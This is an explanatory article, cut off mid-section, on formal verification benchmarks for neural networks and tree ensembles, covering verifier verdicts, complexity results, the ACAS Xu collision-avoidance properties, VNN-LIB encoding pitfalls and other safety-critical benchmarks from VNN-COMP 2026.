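# Benchmarks for formal verification of safety properties in neural networks and tree ensembles

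## What a verifier is asked and what it can answer

Formal verification of a machine learning model means trying to prove mathematically that the model meets a stated requirement on every input in some region. A verifier is a program that takes a trained model and either proves the requirement, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer. Most of this research concerns neural networks, and a smaller part concerns ensembles of decision trees. Interest in verification comes largely from safety-critical uses such as aircraft collision avoidance, where a good average score on test data is not enough.

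### The two kinds of model

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and passes every result through a simple non-linear function. The usual function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, which introduced a verifier of that name, write the values of layer $i$ as

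$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z),$$

where $V_1$ is the input. (The last layer commonly leaves out the ReLU, so that outputs can be negative.) A ReLU is active when it lets its number through and inactive when it returns zero. Once we know which units are active, the whole network is an ordinary linear function, so the network as a whole is a patchwork of linear pieces. The number of patches can grow very fast with the number of units.

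A decision tree sorts an input through a series of comparisons, each of one input value against one threshold, until it arrives at a leaf, which holds the output. All the inputs that arrive at the same leaf form a box: an interval for each input value. A tree ensemble adds up many such trees. In the notation of Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, an ensemble of $B$ trees computes

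$$f(x) = p\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} t_i(x)\right),$$

where each tree $t_i$ is constant on each of its boxes and $p$ is a final adjustment. In a random forest $p$ divides by the number of trees. In a gradient boosting machine that classifies, $p$ is the softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities. The sum of the trees is again constant on boxes, only on many more and smaller ones, so the output of an ensemble moves in jumps where that of a ReLU network moves along slopes.

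### Properties, and why tests do not settle them

A property is a requirement with two parts, a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the general form:

$$x \in D_{in} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in D_{out}.$$

Take an invented braking controller. Its inputs are the distance $d$ to an obstacle in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second, and its output is a braking force from 0 to 1. We want at least half force whenever the obstacle is within 20 metres and the speed lies between 10 and 30:

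$$0 \le d \le 20 \;\text{ and }\; 10 \le v \le 30 \;\Rightarrow\; f(d,v) \ge 0.5.$$

A tester runs the controller at every combination in steps of 0.1 metres and 0.1 metres per second. That makes 40,401 runs, and every one returns 0.9. Now suppose that the network happens to compute

$$f(d,v) = 0.9 - 40\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(d-12.33) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d-12.35) + \mathrm{ReLU}(d-12.37)].$$

The bracket is zero except between 12.33 and 12.37 metres, where it rises to 0.02 and returns to zero. At 12.35 metres the controller brakes with a force of 0.1. The nearest tests, at 12.3 and 12.4 metres, miss this dip in braking force. Three ReLU units are enough to produce it. In a tree, two comparisons can create the same defect by isolating one thin leaf.

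Random tests would do better here, since the force is too low on a strip that fills a thousandth of the region. But larger weights can make the dip a thousand times narrower, and 40,401 random tests would then miss it about 96 times in 100. The number of tests needed also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Trying every combination of ten values for each of five inputs takes 100,000 runs, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

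### The possible verdicts

Verifiers search for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition. For the controller, that would be a distance and a speed within the two ranges that produce a force below 0.5. The query is satisfiable ("sat") if a counterexample exists, which means the property is violated, and unsatisfiable ("unsat") if none exists, which means the property holds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) use the same convention in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on that year's contest between network verifiers.

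The two definite verdicts need very different evidence. Anyone can check a violation by running the model once on the reported input. A verdict that the property holds covers infinitely many inputs, so, as Bunel and colleagues stress, it requires a proof that no counterexample exists, not just a search that failed to find one. They also recast the question as a minimisation. For the controller, a verifier would minimise $f(d,v) - 0.5$ over the region. A positive minimum proves the property and gives the margin by which it holds. Here the minimum is −0.4, at 12.35 metres, and that point is the counterexample.

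A verifier often reaches neither verdict and instead returns "unknown" or runs out of time or memory. These outcomes don't show whether the model satisfies the property. For example, changing the 40 in the controller's formula to 4 makes the lowest braking force 0.82, so the property holds comfortably. But the crudest way of bounding the output, which lets each ReLU vary over its full range independently of the others, allows forces as low as −60.3. A verifier that used only this bound could not prove the property, and it would find no counterexample because none exists.

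### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. It is complete if it reaches a definite verdict on every instance, given enough time. Neither is enough alone, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound, and one that always prints "holds" is complete by this definition. Katz and colleagues prove that the rules of Reluplex are sound and complete, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani claim the same for VoTE, their verifier for tree ensembles.

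Two entrants in the 2026 contest show what it means to lack one of them. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline from RWTH Aachen University, first searches for a counterexample by following gradients and then computes guaranteed limits on the outputs. If those limits rule out a violation, it reports unsat; otherwise it reports unknown. It is incomplete because it has no further step to try, so extra time would not help. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples inputs, runs optimisers from the promising ones and uses the extreme outputs it finds to estimate the output range. The true range is at least as wide as this estimate. SobolBox reports unsat when the estimated range contains no violation, and Ladner and colleagues reproduce the tool's own description of this verdict as "high-confidence but unsound". If such a search missed the strip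 near 12.35 metres on the braking controller, it would certify a dangerous model.

Soundness also depends on whether "the model" means a mathematical formula or the program that computes it. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, so a proof that is correct for the formula can fail for the program. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, $x/(|x|+1)$, which never decreases as $x$ grows in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input about three millionths larger gives slightly less.

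### How hard the question is

Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. In plain words, a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and such a method would also solve thousands of other problems that have resisted for decades. Katz and colleagues argued this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the standard problem of the class. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", and the task is to make all the clauses true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes a clause:

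$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three literals is true and 0 otherwise. If the property requires these results to sum to the number of clauses, any input that meets it is a solution of the formula. A fast verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of that proof and closed them. The original construction did not properly handle inputs that are real numbers rather than just 0 and 1. The argument that answers are quick to check relied on the unproven assumption that a counterexample can be written down in reasonable space. Their repair locates the difficulty more exactly, in the choice of which ReLUs are active. Once that choice is fixed, the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The problem also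 becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

Sälzer and Lange show that finding a counterexample stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Proving that a property holds is the complementary problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is coNP-hard even when the property is only that one output of a one-hidden-layer network stays below a threshold. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), no general method can do essentially better than simple enumeration in how its running time grows with the number of inputs.

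Verifying tree ensembles is hard for the same reason. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) also starts from 3-SAT and gives each clause its own tree. The one leaf where the clause is false has a value of minus the number of clauses, and every other leaf has a value of 1. With 13 clauses, an assignment that satisfies them all scores 13, while a single false clause makes the total −1 or lower. Deciding whether the ensemble's output can be positive therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

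A single tree, by contrast, is easy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, verify one in time proportional to its size, since it is enough to look at each leaf whose box overlaps the region in question. The trouble starts when trees combine, because the verifier must then find out which leaves of different trees a single input can reach together. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ inputs, Chen and colleagues bound the time for an exact robustness check by

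$$\min\{O(n^K),\; O((2Kn)^d)\}.$$

For a fixed, small number of inputs this is polynomial, but it can still be large. With 100 trees of 32 leaves and five inputs, the second term is about $10^{19}$. Another option is to restrict the model. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara and Prezza (2023) train a special class of ensembles whose robustness can be checked in polynomial time, with some loss of accuracy.

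These results all concern the worst case. They rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every query, unless P = NP. A verifier that split on every unit of a network with 300 ReLUs would face $2^{300}$ linear programs, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues still proved properties of networks of that size, because their search could ignore many of the units. For robustness, Manino and colleagues report that the best tools now handle networks with more than a million neurons, though going beyond a few million remains a challenge. Two queries about the same model can differ enormously in running time, and it is hard to tell in advance which will be slower.

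### Local robustness and other requirements

The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness: a classifier's decision should stay the same for all inputs within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of a given input $c$. As a formula,

$$\|x - c\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max_j f_j(x) = \arg\max_j f_j(c),$$

where $f_j$ is the score of class $j$ and the norm measures the largest change in any single input value. In an image benchmark from the 2026 contest $\epsilon$ is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Some definitions, including that of Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, also demand that the unchanging decision be the correct one.

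Robustness is popular partly because it needs no knowledge of the application: any labelled example will serve as $c$. For the same reason it says little about safety. A controller that never brakes is perfectly robust. Requirements that describe what the system should actually do take other forms:

- **Output range:** the braking force stays between 0 and 1 for every permitted input.
- **Required or forbidden decision in a region:** ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.
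- **Monotonicity:** at the same distance, a higher speed never leads to weaker braking.
- **Equivalence:** a compressed copy of a model agrees with the original on every input, up to a stated tolerance.
- **Invariant over a state space:** once the controlled system is inside a given set of states, it stays there.

Monotonicity and equivalence are relational properties, which compare two outputs instead of judging one.

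### What a benchmark adds

A single proof establishes one property of one model, but it doesn't show whether the verifier is any good, since the query may have been easy. To judge that, we have to run several verifiers on the same queries. Ladner and colleagues use "instance" for one model, one property and one time limit, and "benchmark" for a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with a hundred images to be checked for robustness.

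Sharing all three parts is important when comparing verifiers. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani object that an earlier comparison of tree verifiers used different models and time limits for different tools, so its timings were not comparable. When they compared their own tool, VoTE, with Silva, they found that Silva stored leaf values as 32-bit integers and normalised them during analysis, while VoTE stored them as 64-bit floating-point numbers. They had to add the same normalisation to VoTE so that both tools would interpret the model in the same way.

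In practice, completeness depends on the time limit, because a verifier that would answer after a year is counted as not having answered. The meaning of a score also depends on how the instances were chosen. For a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, the proposers removed images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that a simple method could already prove robust. The share of instances a tool solves there measures how well it handles the harder cases that remain, and can't be used to estimate how often vision transformers are robust.

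## The ACAS Xu networks and their ten properties

The best-known safety properties for neural networks come from aircraft collision avoidance. Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a warning system developed in response to midair collisions. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, which the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA were still developing at the time of *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). ACAS Xu is the ACAS X version for unmanned aircraft.

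ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories to the aircraft that carries it, the ownship. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is necessary. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

### From a cost table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X modeled the choice of advisories as a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a series of decisions made under uncertainty. They assigned a high cost to collisions and a low cost to unnecessary alerts. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the end of an encounter to calculate the expected cost of every advisory in every situation. These expected costs are stored in a large table. The system looks up its current situation in the table and issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

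According to Katz and colleagues, this table takes over 2 GB of memory, which raised concerns about certified avionics hardware. The developers first trained a single neural network to approximate the table. It needed far less memory, but they wanted faster lookups, so they split the table into parts and trained a small network on each. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that this made the compressed system as fast as the original table, and that it performed as well as the table in simulation.

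Seven quantities describe an encounter:

| Quantity | Symbol | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from ownship to intruder | $\rho$ | 0 to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | $\theta$ | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ radians |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | $\psi$ | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ radians |
| Speed of the ownship | $v_{own}$ | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
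| Speed of the intruder | $v_{int}$ | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until loss of vertical separation | $\tau$ | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | $a_{prev}$ | clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right |

Angles are measured counter-clockwise, so a positive $\theta$ puts the intruder on the left. There is one network for each combination of the 5 previous advisories and 9 times to loss of vertical separation, 45 in total. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs. Katz and colleagues write $N_{x,y}$ for the network with the $x$-th previous advisory and the $y$-th time in the table above. For example, $N_{2,3}$ applies when the previous advisory was weak left and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 5 seconds.

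Each of the 45 networks has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The scores approximate costs, so the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks take about 2.4 MB, consistent with the paper's figure of less than 3 MB.

Compressing the table into neural networks made the system harder to certify. An engineer could in principle check every entry in a finite table, but a network also returns an answer at every point between the entries. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such simulation insufficient for the networks and made verifying them the main test of Reluplex.

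### The ten properties

The properties express three expectations: the system gives no unnecessary turning advisories, its advice is consistent within a region where one advisory is clearly right, and it does not advise strong turns when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time. The numbers in the table below come from the paper's appendix. Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Any input not listed in a row can take any value in its range.

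| No. | Situation | Input ranges | Required output | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship | $\rho$ at least 55947.691; $v_{own}$ at least 1145; $v_{int}$ at most 60 | The score of clear of conflict is at most 1500 | All 45 |
| 2 | As in property 1 | As in property 1 | Clear of conflict does not have the highest score | The 36 with $x \ge 2$ |
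| 3 | The intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship | $\rho$ from 1500 to 1800; $\theta$ within 0.06 of zero; $\psi$ at least 3.10; $v_{own}$ at least 980; $v_{int}$ at least 960 | Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score | All except $N_{1,7}$, $N_{1,8}$ and $N_{1,9}$ |
| 4 | The intruder is straight ahead and flying away, but more slowly than the ownship | $\rho$ from 1500 to 1800; $\theta$ within 0.06 of zero; $\psi$ exactly zero; $v_{own}$ at least 1000; $v_{int}$ from 700 to 800 | Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score | All except $N_{1,7}$, $N_{1,8}$ and $N_{1,9}$ |
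| 5 | The intruder is near and approaching from the left | $\rho$ from 250 to 400; $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.4; $\psi$ from $-\pi$ to $-\pi + 0.005$; $v_{own}$ from 100 to 400; $v_{int}$ from 0 to 400 | Strong right has the lowest score | $N_{1,1}$ |
| 6 | The intruder is sufficiently far away | $\rho$ from 12000 to 62000; $\theta$ from 0.7 to $\pi$ or from $-\pi$ to $-0.7$; $\psi$ from $-\pi$ to $-\pi + 0.005$; $v_{own}$ from 100 to 1200; $v_{int}$ from 0 to 1200 | Clear of conflict has the lowest score | $N_{1,1}$ |
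| 7 | The vertical separation is large | $\rho$ from 0 to 60760; $\theta$ and $\psi$ from $-\pi$ to $\pi$; $v_{own}$ from 100 to 1200; $v_{int}$ from 0 to 1200 | Neither strong left nor strong right has the lowest score | $N_{1,9}$ |
| 8 | The vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left | $\rho$ from 0 to 60760; $\theta$ from $-\pi$ to $-0.75\pi$; $\psi$ within 0.1 of zero; $v_{own}$ and $v_{int}$ from 600 to 1200 | Weak left or clear of conflict has the lowest score | $N_{2,9}$ |
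| 9 | An intruder is nearby and the previous advisory was weak right | $\rho$ from 2000 to 7000; $\theta$ from $-0.4$ to $-0.14$; $\psi$ from $-\pi$ to $-\pi + 0.01$; $v_{own}$ from 100 to 150; $v_{int}$ from 0 to 150 | Strong left has the lowest score | $N_{3,3}$ |
| 10 | The intruder is far away | $\rho$ from 36000 to 60760; $\theta$ from 0.7 to $\pi$; $\psi$ from $-\pi$ to $-\pi + 0.01$; $v_{own}$ from 900 to 1200; $v_{int}$ from 600 to 1200 | Clear of conflict has the lowest score | $N_{4,5}$ |

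*Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example from MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, has an error in its copy of this list. It gives the intruder speed for property 4 as 0 to 400, but the paper has 700 to 800.

The requirements take three forms. Properties 1 and 2 limit the score for "clear of conflict", property 1 by a fixed number and property 2 by comparison with the other four scores. Neither determines which advisory the network will issue, so a network can satisfy both and still advise a turn away from an intruder ten miles off.

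Properties 3, 4 and 7 forbid certain advisories. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 each require one specific advisory, and property 8 allows either of two. Forbidding both strong turns is equivalent to requiring one of the other three advisories, so MathWorks groups properties 3, 4, 7 and 8 together as those with more than one acceptable answer.

The regions differ greatly in size. Property 7 covers every input its network is meant to handle, while property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the same space. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would reach each other in under a second. In property 4, the relative heading is exactly zero, so only four inputs can vary.

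### From 171 queries to 186

The networks column of the table adds up to 171 queries. VNN-COMP uses 186 instances, because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, it follows later work by the original authors and checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks:

$$45 + 36 + 42 + 42 + 6 = 171, \qquad 4 \times 45 + 6 = 186.$$

The benchmark also tests property 2 on the nine networks whose previous advisory was clear of conflict, and properties 3 and 4 on $N_{1,7}$, $N_{1,8}$ and $N_{1,9}$. In 2026 each instance had a time limit of 116 seconds, for a total of 21,576 seconds, just under the contest's cap of six hours per benchmark.

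A violation among the 15 extra instances does not necessarily mean that the network gives bad advice. MathWorks ran all 186 instances and found that 137 held, 47 were violated and two timed out. Properties 3 and 4 held on every network for which Katz and colleagues had stated them, but failed on all three added networks. Those three apply when the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 60, 80 or 100 seconds. An intruder straight ahead but well above or below is no immediate threat, so "clear of conflict" may be good advice. That is probably why the original list left these networks out.

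Katz and colleagues found violations of Property 2 on 35 of their 36 networks. They later judged these acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn, they may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. On the nine added networks, MathWorks found five more violations, on $N_{1,2}$ to $N_{1,6}$. The original explanation doesn't cover these because the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and a preference for repeating it should lower its score rather than maximise it.

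None of this affects comparisons between verifiers, because every instance still has one correct verdict. But the 47 violations can't be counted as 47 faults in a collision avoidance system, because 11 come from instances outside the original scope and most of the rest are violations of property 2 that Katz and colleagues had already accepted.

### Writing property 3 as a VNN-LIB file

The contest has used VNN-LIB, a text format for giving properties to verifiers, since its second edition. Version 1.0 is a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic. For ACAS Xu, a VNN-LIB file names the inputs $X_0$ to $X_4$ and the outputs $Y_0$ to $Y_4$, and lists constraints on them. The constraints describe a counterexample, so they combine the precondition with the *negation* of the required output.

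Property 3 gives only one bound for some inputs, so the other must come from the limits of the input space. For $N_{1,1}$, the relative heading then runs from 3.10 to $\pi$, the ownship's speed from 980 to 1,200 and the intruder's from 960 to 1,200.

The next step is to rescale these numbers, because the developers normalised the inputs before training. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that passes one specification to several verifiers, gives scaled bounds for properties 1 and 3. They correspond to

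$$X_0 = \frac{\rho - 19791.091}{60261}, \quad X_1 = \frac{\theta}{2\pi}, \quad X_2 = \frac{\psi}{2\pi}, \quad X_3 = \frac{v_{own} - 650}{1100}, \quad X_4 = \frac{v_{int} - 600}{1200}.$$

A distance of 1,500 feet becomes $(1500 - 19791.091)/60261 \approx -0.3035$, and 1,800 feet becomes about −0.2986. Properties 1 and 2 use the odd figure of 55947.691 feet because the formula scales it to exactly 0.6.

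Then comes the negation. Property 3 requires that clear of conflict, $Y_0$, does not have the lowest score. In other words, at least one turn must score lower:

$$Y_1 < Y_0 \;\lor\; Y_2 < Y_0 \;\lor\; Y_3 < Y_0 \;\lor\; Y_4 < Y_0.$$

To negate a chain of "or", negate each part and join the parts with "and":

$$Y_0 \le Y_1 \;\land\; Y_0 \le Y_2 \;\land\; Y_0 \le Y_3 \;\land\; Y_0 \le Y_4.$$

The `assert` lines in the file must all hold at once, so each comparison gets its own line. Text after a semicolon is a comment.

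```
(declare-const X_0 Real)  ; distance
(declare-const X_1 Real)  ; direction of intruder
(declare-const X_2 Real)  ; heading of intruder
(declare-const X_3 Real)  ; speed of ownship
(declare-const X_4 Real)  ; speed of intruder
(declare-const Y_0 Real)  ; clear of conflict
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)
(declare-const Y_3 Real)
(declare-const Y_4 Real)

; precondition
(assert (>= X_0 -0.3035311561))
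(assert (<= X_0 -0.2985528119))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.0095492966))
(assert (<= X_1 0.0095492966))
(assert (>= X_2 0.4933803236))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
(assert (>= X_3 0.3))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
(assert (>= X_4 0.3))
(assert (<= X_4 0.5))

; negated requirement: clear of conflict has the lowest score
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The file does not name a network, so the same file works for all 45. If the verifier returns unsat, the property holds. If it returns sat, it should also return five input values, which can be converted back into an encounter by reversing the scaling (an $X_0$ of −0.3 is a distance of about 1,713 feet). In CAISAR's own run, which had a ten-minute limit, the verifier nnenum proved the property on $N_{1,1}$, but another verifier, Marabou, timed out.

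The other properties need different combinations of clauses. Property 5 requires strong right to have the lowest score, so a counterexample is any input on which at least one other advisory scores lower, and the negation is an "or" of four comparisons. The negation of property 7 is an "or" of two groups, one in which strong left scores lower than all the others and one in which strong right does. A counterexample to property 8 is an input on which one of the other three turns scores lower than both weak left and clear of conflict, which gives an "or" of three groups of two comparisons. Property 6 also has an "or" in its precondition, because the intruder may be on either side.

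Some verifiers accept only part of this. Marabou did not support "or", so CAISAR splits such a goal into separate queries and combines the answers. MathWorks had a function that could check only whether one class always wins, and moved the rest of the property into the network. Since

$$\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),$$

a few extra layers can reduce the five scores to two, one for the best permitted advisory and one for the best forbidden advisory. The property holds if the permitted one always wins. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *DNNV*, automate this kind of translation for 13 verifiers.

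VNN-LIB 1.0 can express all ten properties, because each compares two scores or one score with a constant. But it had no precise syntax or standard parser, so every team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can describe properties that involve several networks.

### Common encoding mistakes

A wrong file usually produces no error message. The verifier answers a different question, and the answer looks like any other verdict.

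The ACAS Xu networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the class with the highest. If someone encodes property 3 as "clear of conflict does not have the highest score", the verifier will report a violation when the network gives clear of conflict the worst score, as it should when an aircraft is approaching head-on. MathWorks multiplies the last layer by −1 so that the highest score is best. Requirements copied from the original convention must then be converted, so every "lowest" in the list becomes "highest" and the limit in property 1 changes from at most 1500 to at least −1500.

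Entering the unscaled distance of 1500 feet for $X_0$, instead of the scaled value −0.3035, places the intruder about 90 million feet away, more than twice the diameter of the Earth. The network still returns five scores for that input, and a verifier can still prove things about them. Output thresholds need scaling too. In the CAISAR file, the threshold of 1500 in property 1 becomes 3.9911. Leaving it at 1500 sets the limit about 376 times too high, so a proof of the property shows almost nothing useful.

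A verifier searches for inputs that satisfy the negation of a property, so forgetting to negate the property makes every input on which the network behaves correctly a counterexample. Confusing "and" with "or" is harder to notice. If the negation of property 3 used "or", the verifier would report a violation whenever "clear of conflict" scored better than even one of the four turns, rather than all four. Someone can at least check this false alarm by inspecting the input that the verifier returns.

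The opposite confusion is more dangerous because it can make a network that breaks the property appear to satisfy it. Writing the four comparisons of property 5 on separate lines joins them with "and", so the verifier looks for an input on which strong right is worse than *all* the other advisories. If a network scores strong right at 0.3, weak right at 0.2 and the rest at 0.4, it wrongly advises weak right, but the faulty query doesn't match. If no input matches, the verdict is unsat, which is taken to mean that the property holds.

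Both scaled distance bounds in property 3 are negative, so it is easy to swap the lower and upper bounds by mistake. Swapping them makes the input region empty, because no number is both at least −0.2986 and at most −0.3035. The verifier will then correctly report unsat for any network.

**The order of the outputs.** Katz and colleagues list the previous advisories in the order clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right, and *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, lists the outputs in the same order. But the main text of Katz and colleagues' paper puts both right turns before the left ones, and CAISAR lists strong left before weak right. Mixing up the turns doesn't affect property 3, which treats all four alike, but it could affect property 5.

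CAISAR's explanation and code for property 3 differ on whether clear of conflict counts as having the lowest score when it ties with a turn. A tie satisfies the property in the explanation but violates it in the code. This affects only inputs where the scores are exactly equal, but a counterexample can be one of those inputs.

Two quick checks catch most of these errors. The first is to run the network at the centre of the region and see whether the inputs and the advice make sense in feet and degrees. The second is to try the file on networks with known verdicts. Property 3 should be unsat on $N_{1,1}$ and sat on $N_{1,7}$.

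### Why this set became the standard one

CAISAR attributes the benchmark's popularity to its "low dimensionality and well-defined semantics". With only five inputs, researchers can plot two at a time and use methods that cut the input region into boxes, which become impractical for an image with thousands of pixels. Each input is also a physical quantity, so a counterexample describes an encounter that an engineer can picture. Engineers can also check the counterexample against the original cost table. Katz and colleagues did this when they found a counterexample to property 8, and confirmed a discrepancy that had already appeared in simulations. Most image benchmarks have no comparable reference, because nobody has a separate definition of the right answer for every possible picture.

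The set also varies widely in difficulty. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries did not finish. A new verifier could therefore solve some queries right away and still have room to improve on others.

Availability also mattered. Katz and colleagues put their implementation and experiments online, although the networks were in Reluplex's own format and the properties were written into the program itself. Shriver and colleagues describe how others converted the benchmark for their own tools, and they count five verifier papers that used it. None of the other 18 benchmarks in their survey appeared in more than three papers. They contrast ACAS Xu with DAVE, which came with the verifier Neurify and was also tied to one tool's format. They considered DAVE promising, but no other verifier had used it.

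By 2026 the ACAS Xu networks were also being used to build new benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, which takes existing instances, including some from ACAS Xu, and rewrites each network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Its proposers argue that many established instances no longer reveal differences between modern verifiers because they have become too easy or too hard.

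## Properties taken from other safety-critical systems

The ten ACAS Xu requirements fit VNN-LIB 1.0 easily, but requirements from other fields are often harder to express in it. The right steering command for a taxiing aircraft depends on its position, so the limits on the output change with the input. The equations for a power grid include sines and cosines, which the format lacks. Such benchmarks usually use a network that was modified so that the requirement could be written in the format.

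The table covers five of these benchmarks, with sizes and results from Ladner and colleagues. The verdicts come from the best tool on each benchmark, and the last column shows how many of the 13 entrants solved every instance.

| Benchmark | System | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Held | Violated | Best share solved | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL CNN | Remaining-life estimator | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 100% | 7 |
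| LinearizeNN | Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 100% | 9 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 100% | 2 |
| ml4acopf | Power-grid optimiser | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 98.6% | 0 |

Here, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The quadrotor network is by far the smallest, but only two tools proved any of its properties.

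### Remaining life of an aircraft component

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, proposed a benchmark on remaining useful life, the time before a part such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump needs repair or replacement. Three convolutional networks, which slide small filters along their input, estimate this time from sensor readings taken over time. A reliable estimate would let operators service parts when the parts need it instead of on a fixed schedule.

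Let $x^0$ be a recorded set of readings and $f(x)$ the estimate. The robustness properties let between 2 and 16 of the readings vary by 5% to 40% and require the estimate to stay close to its original value:

$$|x_i - x^0_i| \le \delta_i \text{ for } i \in S,\;\; x_i = x^0_i \text{ otherwise} \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x) - f(x^0)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The monotonicity properties shift readings in one direction by 5% to 20%. If the shift $s$ indicates more wear, for example, the estimate must not rise:

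$$f(x^0 + s) \le f(x^0).$$

The if-then properties give a range for each input and an expected range for the answer:

$$l_i \le x_i \le u_i \text{ for all } i \;\Rightarrow\; a \le f(x) \le b.$$

Monotonicity normally compares two runs of a network, which VNN-LIB 1.0 can't express. It can be expressed here because one of the two inputs is a fixed recording, so $f(x^0)$ can be computed beforehand and written into the file as a number. However, a proof then covers only shifts from that one recording.

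Seven tools solved all 62 instances. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, proved all 45 properties that hold but found none of the 17 violations. SobolBox, the sampling tool with unsound proofs, found all 17 violations but reported only one property as holding. The two tools' scores therefore depend heavily on how many violated properties the proposers included.

### A taxiing aircraft that steers by camera

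The controller in LinearizeNN uses camera images to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A query over every pixel would have thousands of inputs. Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* by connecting the controller to an image generator, a network that produces the view from a given position. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak reused their model when they proposed the benchmark. The combined network has only four inputs: the distance $p$ from the centre line, the heading error $\theta$, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that change the surroundings in the image. A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include everything a real camera would see.

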